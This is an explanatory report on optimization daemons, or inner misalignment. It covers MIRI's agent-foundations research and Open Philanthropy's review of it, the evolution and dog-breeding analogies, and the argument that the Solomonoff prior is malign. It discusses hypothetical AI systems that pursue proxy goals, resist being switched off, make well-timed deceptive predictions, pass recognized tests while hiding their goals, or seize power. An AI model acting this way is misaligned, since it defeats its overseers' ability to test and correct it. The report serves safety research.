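# Optimization daemons and the case for agent theory in machine-learning safety

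## MIRI's theory of ideal agents and the doubt about its relevance

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that does research in mathematics and computer science to reduce the risks from advanced artificial intelligence. From 2013 its main project was a theory of how an ideal agent should reason and decide. An agent is any system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Critics doubted that such a theory would help with AI built by machine learning, where a system learns its behaviour from data. Between 2016 and 2018, researchers at and around MIRI answered partly with the idea of an optimization daemon. This is an optimizer that arises inside a system because some other process searched hard for good solutions, and it may pursue goals of its own. If training can produce reasoners like that, a theory of reasoning might apply even to systems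 that nobody designed using the theory.

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its co-founder and later a senior researcher, was among the first to write at length about how to give a very capable machine goals that are good for humanity. According to Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that reviewed MIRI's work in 2016, the institute spent several of its early years mainly on writing for the public, influencing intellectuals and co-hosting a conference. It took its present name in 2013 and turned to technical research. It stayed small (about $2 million a year in 2016) and outside academia.

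### What the theory was meant to do

Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director at the time of the review, and his colleague Benya Fallenstein had set out the research programme in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014). They called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals, and they saw several separate problems in building one. Someone has to specify the goals, the system has to accept correction because its programmers will make mistakes, and it has to pursue its goals reliably, even in situations its programmers never imagined. They named this last problem highly reliable agent design (HRAD) and thought it offered the most questions that people could start on immediately.

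HRAD had four topics. The first was world-models. Standard theory puts the learner outside the world it learns about and has observations reach it through a channel, whereas a real machine is a physical part of its world. Decision theory, the second topic, has a related gap. A deterministic program will take exactly one action, so it is unclear what it means to compare that action with the ones it "could" have taken. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma against a perfect copy of itself. (In this game each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither betrays than if both do.) Standard causal reasoning holds the copy's move fixed and recommends betrayal, although the copy will make the same move as the program. The third topic, Vingean reflection, is the problem of how an agent can trust a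 successor smarter than itself, whose moves it cannot work out in advance. The fourth is logical uncertainty, the subject of most of the work that Open Philanthropy later examined.

Soares and Fallenstein used the history of computer chess to argue for doing the theory first. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere mechanism could play chess, because no move follows of necessity from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealized way to play, which was to lay out the tree of all possible moves and replies and work backwards from the ends. No computer can build the full tree, but programmers needed the idea of it before they could say what a practical shortcut approximated or why they should expect it to work. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar theoretical basis for general intelligence. They granted that people might well build very capable systems from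 heuristics they poorly understood, but this worried them because they thought it unlikely that anyone could then align such systems.

Logical uncertainty is the easiest of the four topics to show in miniature. How sure should one be that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7? Someone who has not done the calculation would sensibly answer about 10%. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, point out that ordinary probability theory forbids this answer. Let φ stand for the claim that the digit is a 7, and suppose that φ is true. A true mathematical claim follows from anything, so in particular

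(1 + 1 = 2) ⇒ φ.

The laws of probability require that if A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B). Let φ be a claim about a digit of π. If φ is true, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, so a reasoner who obeys these laws must be at least as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2, which means completely sure. If φ is false, the same argument applied to its negation gives φ probability 0. Such a reasoner therefore already knows every digit of π. A computer can find the 87,653rd digit quickly, but no machine can compute the 10^100th, and a real reasoner has to form some view about facts it can't compute, for instance when it needs to predict the output of a long computation.

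The remedy proposed by Garrabrant and colleagues treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 10 cents expresses 10% confidence. Prices count as reasonable if no trading strategy that a computer can run efficiently (in polynomial time) can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can meet this standard, and that such prices have many desirable properties. For example, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" settles near 10 cents for large n if no efficient method predicts the digits. But they call the result "ultimately impractical". The algorithm wastes computing power, and most of its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is.

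### How machine learning differs

In machine learning, the designers choose an objective, which is a numerical score for how well a system does a task, such as the share of photographs it labels correctly or the points it wins in a game. They also choose the layout of a neural network, which is in effect a very long formula with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training is then a search for weights that score well. A "search" here is any process that tries out candidates and moves towards better ones.

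The usual method is gradient descent. A computer runs the network on some examples and measures its error L. For each weight it calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats the whole procedure many times over. In symbols, each step replaces the weights θ with

θ − η∇L(θ),

where ∇L(θ) is the list of slopes, one for each weight, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step.

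Nobody writes the rule that the finished network follows, and often nobody could. Soares and Fallenstein themselves note that programming a rule for spotting cats in pictures by hand is implausible, while a system that learns to spot them is quite feasible. Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, observed in *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work* (2017) that in the most common approaches a system's ways of making decisions are also "implicitly learned" while training fits some function to the data.

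This makes it hard to say what kind of reasoning a trained network does. One especially important kind is what people in this debate call consequentialist reasoning, which means choosing actions by predicting their consequences and comparing these with a goal. The term doesn't refer to an ethical doctrine here. A traditional chess program reasons this way because a programmer wrote the code that looks ahead. But gradient descent changes a network's weights according to the score alone, so a network that plans and one with a huge stock of good reflexes are equally acceptable outcomes if they score the same.

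Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher at OpenAI by early 2017, introduced the term *prosaic AI* for advanced AI that people might build by scaling and refining methods like these, without new insight into the nature of intelligence. He had also collaborated with MIRI and advised Open Philanthropy, so he knew both sides of the dispute well. He took a doctorate in learning theory and eventually ran OpenAI's language-model alignment team (Filan, 2021).

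In May 2016 MIRI announced a second research agenda, focused on machine learning and led by Jessica Taylor. She was a recent recruit and, according to Open Philanthropy, the only staff member with much hands-on experience in the field. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) surveyed eight research areas, mostly on how to specify good objectives and how to avoid harm when an objective is slightly wrong. HRAD remained the larger part of MIRI's research, though, and was the part Open Philanthropy set out to assess.

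### Open Philanthropy's review

The review covered five papers or results from the previous eighteen months that MIRI considered among its best. Four dealt with logical uncertainty, and the fifth, by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, dealt with software that can check proofs about software like itself. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff, partly to learn what an additional recruit would contribute and partly so that Christiano would not have to judge his own collaborations.

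Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei took part as technical advisers. Two of them read each of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. The last item, an early version of logical induction, was still unpublished and confidential, so only Christiano and Dewey assessed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and its relevance to safety. The process ended with a day-long meeting.

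Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on its agenda, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks from advanced AI compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. It likened MIRI's total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Opinions of the individual papers varied a lot. One outside reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results of a paper on delayed feedback in a day or two. The reviewer of Fallenstein and Kumar's paper guessed that only about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately.

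The question of relevance is the one that matters for daemons, but fewer people judged it. Open Philanthropy had commissioned the academics mainly to help it judge progress, and it relied on the advisers and Dewey to assess relevance. Open Philanthropy called its conclusion on relevance "particularly tentative", and some advisers thought that a version of MIRI's direction could be very valuable if someone pursued it well. Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic. However, the advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks.

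The grant reflected this mixture. Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 for one year and decided against giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have closed much of MIRI's funding gap. It said one could have made a case for any annual figure between nothing and $1.5million. Its reasons for giving something were its own uncertainty, the small number of people working on the problem, and MIRI's early part in drawing attention to it. The grant was still the largest MIRI had received, according to MIRI (2016). In October 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a renewal of $3.75 million over three years.

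### The case against relevance

Three of the papers' reviews are public, and it is there that one finds the reasons behind the doubt. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), one adviser expects future agents to be heuristic reasoners, which use logic when it is handy but do not fundamentally work by proving theorems, and doubts that puzzles in the foundations of logic bear on them. Another thinks it likely that people will have to train systems to reason well and then find out by experiment how reliable they are. (The same adviser warns that anyone who finds the matter open-and-shut has probably not engaged seriously with MIRI's side, and rates the Fallenstein and Kumar paper about as promising as other safety research.)

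The most detailed objection concerns a precursor of logical induction. The adviser notes that its guarantees cover what a reasoner will eventually believe given enough time, whereas a real system reasons for a while and then acts. A reasoner could meet such a guarantee and still be fully confident in an unproved claim today, as long as more computation would correct it. A system that misses some patterns, on the other hand, could be safe if it is as uncertain as it should be. The adviser's model of useful research is a modest fix to Q-learning, a popular way of training systems by reward. Q-learning tends to overestimate how good its situation is, and researchers devised a variant that corrects this and also improves the performance of modern networks.

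No single reviewer made the whole case against the theory's relevance, which is stronger when its parts are combined. Even if MIRI succeeded completely and had a correct account of ideal reasoning, engineers would still pick an objective and train a network on it, and gradient descent would still set the weights by the score. No step of that process uses the theory. The theory would not obviously help after training either, because nobody knows how to check whether a given network approximates the ideal, or in what respect. Working on the theory also leaves researchers less time to study the networks.

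Soares conceded much of this. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016), he wrote that practical advanced AI would almost certainly not be logic-based, and that MIRI used logic because it was the simplest formal setting for studying reasoners who cannot deduce everything. He also did not expect people to understand the first smarter-than-human systems in a principled way by default. He differed in being more pessimistic about aligning such systems without that understanding, and more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of AI came first.

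He also replied to the point about heuristics, arguing that a heuristic will probably fail if it approximates a method that would fail, so it is useful to know which methods work in principle. This seems right if the heuristics inside a trained system approximate some ideal of reasoning, but a critic who sees a network as a collection of useful reflexes has no reason to accept that they do. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) directed readers to a fuller statement of the motives for HRAD, which Taylor had just written. The review had left open why a theory of ideal agents should matter for systems that nobody designs as agents, and Taylor's statement had to address this.

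## What an optimization daemon is

A theory of agents can apply to systems that nobody designs as agents only if reasoning gets into those systems some other way. Yudkowsky described one such way in *Optimization daemons*, an article on Arbital, a website where he explained ideas in AI safety. The article probably dates from 2016, according to *Mesa-optimization*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of this debate.

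Yudkowsky claims that a system under enough optimization pressure can become an optimizer, or even an intelligence. Optimization pressure is roughly how hard a search pushes towards better candidates. When heavy pressure produces a new optimizer, he calls that optimizer a daemon of whatever applied the pressure. He mainly has in mind optimizers that are powerful or have different goals from the original system, but neither his wording nor the shorter definition in the LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* requires this, so a daemon could in principle be harmless. Because people mostly used the word for optimizers with bad goals, this report uses the neutral phrase *inner reasoner* for goal-directed reasoning that arises inside a trained or searched-for system, whatever its goals are.

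### Humans and the hunger for memory

Yudkowsky's main example is the human species. Natural selection favours DNA that leaves more copies of itself. In one case this produced brains that could predict the results of actions and choose between them. Selection kept brains that wanted things such as food and sex because pursuing these things led to descendants. Then the brains improved further, people began to create and share ideas, and their abilities grew very quickly by evolution's standards. Their circumstances changed so much that pursuing their own goals no longer reliably spread their DNA. For example, a couple can use contraception to have sex without passing on their genes.

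In this terminology, humans are daemons of natural selection. Yudkowsky thinks their emergence was wonderful from a human standpoint, but he warns against expecting an optimizer that arises inside an AI to be humane just because humans turned out more humane than natural selection. He relies on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal.

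His other example concerns an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities about as broad as a person's. The AGI heavily optimizes one of its internal systems, and a daemon emerges there and takes over. The daemon's goal is something that used to correlate with the amount of available RAM, the computer's working memory. Yudkowsky gives no more detail, but suppose the AGI is searching for a subprogram to schedule its computations, and keeps the versions that leave the most memory free. A version that reasons about how to achieve a goal of its own might score very well, as long as that goal correlates with free memory during the search. Later it might find ways to achieve the goal that don't free any memory, or that require control of the whole machine. This could happen even if the AGI's own goals were flawless.

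### A forerunner from 2003

According to the LessWrong Wiki, Wei Dai brought up "a similar idea" on 31 December 2003 on SL4, a mailing list about advanced future technology. Dai has since republished the message in *My 2003 Post on the Evolutionary Argument for AI Misalignment*.

Dai asked why people do not reliably act to spread their genes, given that whole societies were falling below replacement fertility despite unprecedented wealth. He suggested that evolution had two ways of steering people toward reproduction. One was innate desire, which birth control bypassed. The other was beliefs learned in childhood, which could not hold once the printing press let new ideas spread quickly. He expected a superintelligence to get around its makers' built-in constraints just as easily. He proposed building only one superintelligence, or preventing its internal parts from passing each other ideas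 that would undermine those constraints.

The message contains the comparison with evolution and the drift of goals, and it shares with Yudkowsky's article the idea that trouble came when brains exchanged ideas. It lacks the central claim about daemons, that a search might produce a reasoner nobody meant to build. In Dai's message, people build the superintelligence and put in its constraints. There is little sign that the message influenced anyone. Dai had largely forgotten it, and thinks MIRI probably reinvented the idea around 2016. He remembers hearing people at a MIRI workshop talk about inner and outer alignment and thinking the idea was new.

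### Four ways to be safe from daemons

Yudkowsky lists four conditions, and wants at least one of them to hold wherever any optimization is going on.

One possibility is that the pressure is "knowably and reliably" too weak to create a daemon. He thought the pressure seemed too weak in every system at the time, but nobody knew that it was. To meet this condition, someone training a neural network would need to know an amount of training on their task below which no planner will appear. Training steps and computations are easy to count, but no one has a formula for calculating the chance of a planner from them. Training runs have also grown enormously since 2016, so his remark about the systems of that time offers little reassurance about current ones.

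Alternatively, the space of candidates could be so restricted that it contains no daemons, however hard one searches it. For this, the thing under optimization must not be Turing-complete (able in principle to run any program) or otherwise general in what it can compute. A very simple case is a formula that predicts the price of a house from its floor area:

price = a + b × area.

Training chooses only a and b, and no values of these two numbers would produce a planner. Yudkowsky gives a bolder example, a network with three layers and no loops, which he thinks would probably be safe with up to a trillion neurons. But modern networks have many more layers, and a language model that takes the text it has just written as input has a loop. Restricting training to models that cannot plan also presumably rules out the best solutions to tasks that need planning.

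Yudkowsky's other two conditions suppose that an AI is doing the optimizing. It might understand optimization and daemons well enough to avoid creating reasoning mechanisms outside itself. Or it might create subagents, but only ones that share all its goals and safety properties. For example, if the original AI has a low impact and a shutdown button, each subagent must also have a low impact and stop when someone presses that button. The subagents also must not optimize too hard "in conjunction with the original AI," so checking them one at a time isn't enough.

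Neither condition carries over easily to ordinary training, because gradient descent understands nothing and has no safety properties to pass on. People or another AI would have to supply both. To keep reasoners out, they would need to inspect a half-trained network and recognize any reasoning in it. Penalizing that reasoning could then lead to what Yudkowsky calls the nearest unblocked neighbor problem, in which a search that is forbidden one solution tends to find the most similar one still allowed. A penalty on recognizable planning might therefore favour planning that the inspectors don't recognize. To make sure that a reasoner shares their goals, they would have to know what its goals are and whether those goals will persist outside training, which is a large part of the alignment problem.

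### Other things that go wrong

A trained system can also do what its makers didn't want for a more familiar reason, which is that they chose a bad objective. Suppose a company trains a network to run the robots in a warehouse, and scores it by how many parcels leave per hour. If the network learns to throw fragile parcels down a chute because this is faster, it is doing just what the score rewards. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call such a gap between the programmers' intention and the training objective a problem of *outer* alignment. An *inner* alignment problem arises when the trained network is itself an optimizer and its goal differs from the training objective, which can happen even if the company finds a perfect score.

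An overfitted network has learned the peculiarities of its training data too closely, so it might be incompetent in a new warehouse and steer robots into a wall that the old one didn't have. A bug is a programmer's mistake, such as a mistyped line that makes the robots turn left when they should turn right. Someone can find and correct that line, whereas a daemon can appear even if every line of code does what its writer intended.

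To be a daemon of the worrying kind, the warehouse network would have to plan for a goal other than getting parcels out. It might plan to keep the conveyor belt full, because a full belt was how parcels got out during training. In a warehouse with few orders, it might load the belt with empty boxes. If a worker switched the belt off, it might look for a way to switch it back on. Daemons are a special worry because they pursue the wrong goal competently, which an overfitted network wouldn't do.

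The distinction is less clear when an AI builds a successor on purpose. If the warehouse system wrote a better program to replace itself, that would be design, and HRAD research already covered how an agent could trust what it designs. Hubinger and colleagues mostly set this case aside because they think of the outer optimizer as a simple algorithm, not an agent that chooses to create another. Yudkowsky, however, worries about new optimizers that an AGI creates "deliberately or accidentally", and his condition about shared goals covers subagents that it creates knowingly. An AGI that deliberately runs a blind search for a good subprogram, as in the story about RAM, is somewhere in between.

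### Hard cases

All of this depends on what counts as an optimizer, which Yudkowsky's article doesn't define. For Hubinger and colleagues, an optimizer must search internally through possibilities, such as plans, for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap is very good at keeping water in, but it isn't an optimizer because its designer did the searching. *The ground of optimization* proposes a definition based on behavior rather than mechanism. Under this definition, a physical system is optimizing if it tends to move from a wide range of starting points to a small set of target states, even when something disturbs it.

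A policy network for the board game Go may be an optimizer under some of these definitions but not others. The network takes a position and assigns a probability to each possible move. Go programs often combine it with a search written by programmers, but this example concerns the network alone. A good network steers games towards victory against many different opponents, so the network, board and opponent together look like an optimizing system in the behavioural sense. Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, whether the network is an optimizer depends on its internal computation. It may compare sequences of moves or choose good moves without doing so, and one can't tell which from its moves alone. Even if it does search, its goal may simply be to win at Go, as its trainers wanted, in which case it would be a daemon only in the harmless sense.

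The human visual system is also a product of heavy optimization. It may work partly by searching for the interpretation that best fits the signals from the eyes. If so, it might count as an optimizer even on the stricter definition. But it doesn't seem to be an inner reasoner, because it doesn't choose actions by their consequences and it is hard to think of anything it wants.

Cancer does obvious harm without any reasoning. Cells that divide faster crowd out the others, and over time a tumour can become better at evading the body's defences. Gwern's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* treats multicellular life as one of many systems with nested levels of optimization, and one could describe a tumour as a lower level that has escaped from a higher one. But a daemon arises because it did well by the outer search's criterion, whereas selection among whole animals has mostly worked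 against tumours. Tumour cells also don't plan, though that alone doesn't rule tumours out as daemons, since natural selection doesn't plan either and Yudkowsky calls what it does optimization. Still, a theory of how agents should reason doesn't help us understand tumours. Daemons would have to reason to show that such a theory is relevant.

### Is it one problem or many?

These cases are so different that "daemon" may be a label for a family of faults. One objection is that daemons are like code injection, in which an attacker enters text that a program mistakenly runs as commands. Code injection has no deep theory. Security experts know various kinds and have good practices against each, but they would distrust anyone who claimed to sell software immune to all of them. On this view, the idea of a daemon is useful mainly as a prompt to look for problems, and researchers should collect concrete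 cases in actual designs and leave proofs of immunity until last.

The reply is that the danger looks more general than this, and plausibly affects any learning method that searches a rich enough space, including Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that no computer can run. Code injection has some general remedies too. If a database receives its commands and the user's text through separate channels, the text can't be run as a command, which removes a whole class of attacks. However, this remedy works because programmers can state exactly what a command is, and nobody can yet state exactly which settings of a network's weights amount to a daemon. The objection therefore seems right about the order of work, and those who want a theory still have to show that inner reasoners have enough in common for one theory to cover them.

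### Evolution or the dog breeder?

The human case is meant to show that daemons can exist. Natural selection, a search with no foresight, produced humans, who reason and have goals other than the genetic fitness it selected for. Hubinger and colleagues call this "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)" and don't expect it to survive intense scrutiny. An existence proof is weak evidence of how often daemons arise, and Hubinger and colleagues note that most organisms, such as plants, merely follow heuristics that evolution selected.

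Yudkowsky and Soares have since drawn a stronger conclusion in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, on the website If Anyone Builds It. They argue that an AI trained by gradient descent will probably end up with strange goals. One of their examples is squirrels, whose ancestors had to survive winters long before they could have understood what a winter was. Evolution could easily produce an urge to hide nuts, but not a squirrel that hid nuts as part of a plan to pass on its genes. Human taste buds evolved in a similar way, so people like sugar more than they like nutrition as such. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that gradient descent also picks up whatever most easily improves behaviour at once, and that a superintelligence could inherit such drives. A squirrel with an urge isn't a daemon, so their argument is about where a later planner's goals would come from.

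The main objection is that AI developers are in a better position than natural selection. Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, accepts that training a system to maximize reward doesn't generally produce one that is motivated to maximize reward. But he calls natural selection a relatively weak analogy because people can deliberately shape training, and he prefers the analogy of animal breeding. If humans were bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, he expects they would quite likely have these traits across the range of present human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the breeding programme carefully, he thinks it would plausibly fail only far beyond current human abilities.

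*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* uses dogs to develop the point. Breeders decide which environments their animals face and which behaviour to favour, much as developers choose training texts and rewards. Compared with wolves, dogs have lower baseline levels of the stress hormone cortisol and respond strongly to human faces, and many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted. The essay argues that gradient descent should do even better, since it adjusts every weight and doesn't depend on lucky mutations. A language model can also learn a concept such as human welfare, which a dog's genome doesn't contain, though the model won't necessarily act on it. The essay acknowledges that a superintelligent dog might not be safe either, because it might replace humans with owners it liked better.

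Yudkowsky had rejected the distinction in an early comment, which the investor Steve Jurvetson posted for him in *Can friendly AI evolve?* Humans have hundreds of drives, and none exactly matches the single criterion of genetic fitness. He thought that criteria would "splinter" like this in any process that selects for things that merely correlate with its target, including directed evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares now add that developers act like natural selection rather than like an engineer, because they select for behaviour without knowing what produces it. This doesn't fully answer Christiano, because dog breeders didn't know what produced the behaviour either, and they got friendly dogs.

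Two facts about breeding are more telling. Breeders get side effects on traits they aren't watching, such as pugs' breathing problems. They also see their animals in roughly the conditions the animals will live in, whereas a very capable AI might one day have options, such as seizing power, that nobody could realistically test beforehand. Christiano also expects breeding to fail eventually, so the disagreement is partly about how far selection for good behaviour can be trusted.

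In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope disputes what the analogy draws from another part of human evolution, the sudden growth in abilities that Yudkowsky's article describes. Pope argues that this growth happened for reasons specific to evolution, so it gives no grounds for expecting a daemon to outpace the training that produced it.

Dog breeding gives us some evidence about how selection shapes the goals of a creature that already has goals, but none about whether a search can produce a reasoner where there was none. Breeders start with an animal that already has a brain, while a neural network usually starts training with random weights.

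## Daemons in idealized reasoners

Solomonoff induction is a cleaner test than dog breeding of whether a search can produce a reasoner, because it starts with only computer programs, while breeding starts with animals that already have brains. It is an idealized predictor of the kind studied in HRAD, with unlimited computing power and no bugs. In 2016 Christiano argued that reasoners inside some of those programs could still steer its predictions. If he is right, daemons are a problem for the theory of ideal reasoning as well as for trained networks. He thought this overlap might connect MIRI's work to machine learning.

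### Predicting with every program at once

Ray Solomonoff proposed the method in the 1960s. It treats everything observed so far as a string x of zeros and ones, and considers every program whose output begins with x. Each program gets a weight, which halves with every extra bit of length. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives the total weight, called the Solomonoff prior or universal prior, as

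M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p),

where the sum runs over all programs p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. The probability that the next bit is a 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 means x followed by a 1.

Suppose the observations so far are 0101 and only two programs fit them. A 10-bit program prints 01 over and over, and a 14-bit program prints 0101 and then only ones. The shorter program has 2^4 = 16 times the weight of the longer one, so the next bit is a 0 with probability 16/17, or about 94%. If a 0 appears, the longer program no longer fits.

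No computer can do the full calculation, though computable methods can get closer and closer to M. People value the method as an ideal because its total error has a guaranteed limit. Suppose that some 1,020-bit program prints exactly what a certain camera will record. Even if nobody knows which program this is, its weight keeps M of the true record from falling below 2^−1020. The product of the probabilities that the predictor gives to each bit the camera actually records therefore can't fall below 2^−1020 either. If we count giving the truth a probability of 2^−k as a loss of k bits, the predictor's total loss is at most 1,020 bits, however long the camera runs. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, notes that the method has become more visible again in recent years because researchers keep using it in attempts to understand deep learning.

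### Civilizations inside programs

Some short programs simulate whole universes. Conway's Game of Life, for example, is a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules, and it can produce complex patterns. Christiano thinks intelligent life will quite likely appear and spread in a simple, lawful universe that runs for long enough. The Solomonoff prior penalizes a program for its length but not for its running time, so a long simulation does not reduce the program's weight. The program also needs a rule for turning events in its universe into output, such as printing the state of one particular cell at regular intervals.

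If the inhabitants work out their physics and find it very simple, they could infer that some short program generates their universe, and that their behaviour therefore affects the predictions of anyone, in any universe, who uses the Solomonoff prior. Some of them might want to exploit this. They would work out which places in their universe a simple output rule is likely to read, and simulate other universes to find people who rely on the prior for important decisions. At the places they had picked, they would write the data that one of these people is observing, so that their program keeps fitting. When the important decision came, they would write a false prediction that led the person to do what the inhabitants wanted, such as running a program that serves their values.

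A program that simulates our universe and reads the person's camera would give honest predictions, but it could need a lot of code to specify where the camera is and how to turn the camera's physical state into bits. The civilization's program doesn't need that code, because the inhabitants work out both for themselves.

Let the honest program be 1,020 bits long and the civilization's program 1,000 bits. It is only about 2% shorter, but it counts for

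2^−1000 / 2^−1020 = 2^20 = 1,048,576

times as much. If both programs have fitted every observation so far, no other program has much weight, and the two now disagree about the next bit, the predictor sides with the civilization with 99.9999% confidence. Once the camera records the opposite, the civilization's program drops out for good, but by then the person may have done something irreversible. The guarantee about errors doesn't rule this out. A mistake made with that much confidence costs 20 bits, so a budget of 1,020 bits has room for about fifty of them, and they can come at the worst possible moments.

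The true lengths are unknown, but Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, roughly estimates them. The shortest known code for the Game of Life is 6 bytes in one programming language, of which perhaps 4 are real information. Xu allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for the output rule, and suggests a total of about 16 bytes, with a plausible range of 10 to 1,000. By contrast, Xu guesses that it takes at least a million bytes to specify an important decision that someone makes using a particular version of the prior. The figure for the starting pattern seems the least certain, because 8 bytes describe an 8-by-8 block of cells and Xu has no example of such a block that gives rise to life.

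The civilization can also choose its targets. The Solomonoff prior has many versions, because a program's length depends on the programming language. The inhabitants could target only users of versions in which their own universe has an especially short description. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use such a version, so the civilization could put a million to a billion times as much weight behind each target, which is worth 20 to 30 bits. Ignoring unimportant decisions might be worth another 10 bits. Christiano concluded that programs of this kind are probably the largest part of the prior whenever somebody uses it for a decision that matters.

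### How well the argument holds up

As Xu points out, a program that predicts well and then cheats need not be longer than one that only predicts well. The cheating adds no length because no programmer has to write it into the code. The code contains only some physics, a starting pattern and an output rule, and the inhabitants come up with the plan on their own.

A better objection is that the inhabitants can't see the output. They can't tell from inside their universe which cell the program prints, or whether it prints a 0 where they write a 1, so they could only guess. Christiano answers that the honest program has a similar problem, since hardly any simple output rule would happen to read one particular camera on Earth. The civilization can at least write its message in many places and many codes at once. This seems right, but it means the conclusion depends on comparing two tiny probabilities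 that nobody knows how to calculate.

In *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, nostalgebraist doubts that the plan is possible. The inhabitants could influence the true Solomonoff prior, but they couldn't reason about it well enough, because it is uncomputable and they live inside a computable universe, so they can't simulate anyone who uses it. They could simulate people who use a practical approximation, but they couldn't influence that approximation. A practical method would favour programs that run quickly, and theirs has to run an entire universe, most of it irrelevant, before it prints anything useful. One commenter replied that rough knowledge is often enough. For example, an expert on a panel of ten can guess whom a government will trust without simulating the government and the other nine experts. In response, nostalgebraist said that some idealizations leave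 out a small effect that changes the whole result, like a theory of flight that ignores the thin layer of air next to the wing.

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) moved partway towards Christiano. Wyeth had thought that if we might be living in a simulation, a good predictor should take that possibility into account, and that it would be wrong to call the result an attack. Wyeth changed position because of a flaw in Solomonoff induction, which does not build in the assumption that it runs on a computer. It treats the inside of a star as just as likely a source of its observations as a machine on an inhabited planet, so a program that simply describes our world needs extra bits to specify the machine. A simulating civilization that is interested only in decision-makers avoids the need for most of those bits. Soares and Fallenstein had criticized the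 same flaw in their work on world-models, where they objected that standard theory places the learner outside its world. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) set out to prove that failures of this type occur in AIXI, an ideal agent that plans using a predictor much like Solomonoff's.

Even so, Wyeth guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice. Life in the other universe would have to evolve fairly early, because pointing to a very late moment may take many bits. The inhabitants would need a lot of computing power and a strong wish to influence other universes. Their program would also lose weight as time passed and nobody interfered.

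In the comments on Wyeth's post, one commenter proposed a computable version that considers only programs up to a certain length and running time, and has a similar guarantee about errors. Another replied that such a limit would exclude our universe, which takes far too long to simulate. The programs that did well would instead be whatever efficient predictors the search found, and a predictor with goals could wait for a good time to make its false prediction. This scenario involves no alien universe and is much closer to the worry about machine learning.

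Matolcsi (2024) argues in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* that the problem does not depend on Solomonoff induction. An honest, superintelligent oracle might reason that civilizations run many simulations of oracles at pivotal moments, because these take few resources, and that it is probably in one. It would then predict what the simulators would show it. Matolcsi's remedy is to weigh each possibility by how much the decision matters in it. A choice made in the real world can affect a large part of a universe, whereas one made in a simulation using few resources affects very little, so it makes sense to act mostly as if the world is real. The mistake was to ask for a probability when people cared about expected value. This remedy only helps a system that already has the right values. If the system has to learn its values by making predictions, the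 simulators could interfere with that learning too.

All this makes the claim that civilizations dominate the prior look doubtful. A more modest claim seems solid, namely that a predictor can have an excellent guarantee about its total errors and still be vulnerable to a few well-timed ones.

### Too much computation or too little

Christiano attributed the problem with Solomonoff induction to "too much compute", since its search includes programs that run long enough to contain civilizations. He suspected that more realistic processes, such as human evolution, also have a problem with daemons, "though in a different shape". Wei Dai asked whether evolution's problem was too little computation. If people had evolved with only the goal of leaving as many descendants as possible, they wouldn't have had the computing power to work out how. Instead, they evolved goals that had been useful steps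 towards it, like eating tasty food and making friends.

In reply, Christiano distinguished between upstream and downstream daemons. If a search selects for some result X, an upstream daemon wants something that leads to X, while a downstream daemon wants something that X leads to. People who want food are upstream daemons of natural selection, because eating helps them have children. The civilization in the Solomonoff prior is a downstream daemon, because it wants influence and predicts accurately to get it.

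Upstream and downstream daemons call for different precautions. An upstream daemon goes wrong when the link between its goal and X breaks, as it does with contraception, and testers might discover this by trying a wider range of situations. A downstream daemon has a reason to pass any test it recognizes as a test. Christiano thought upstream daemons were much more likely, but also much easier to deal with.

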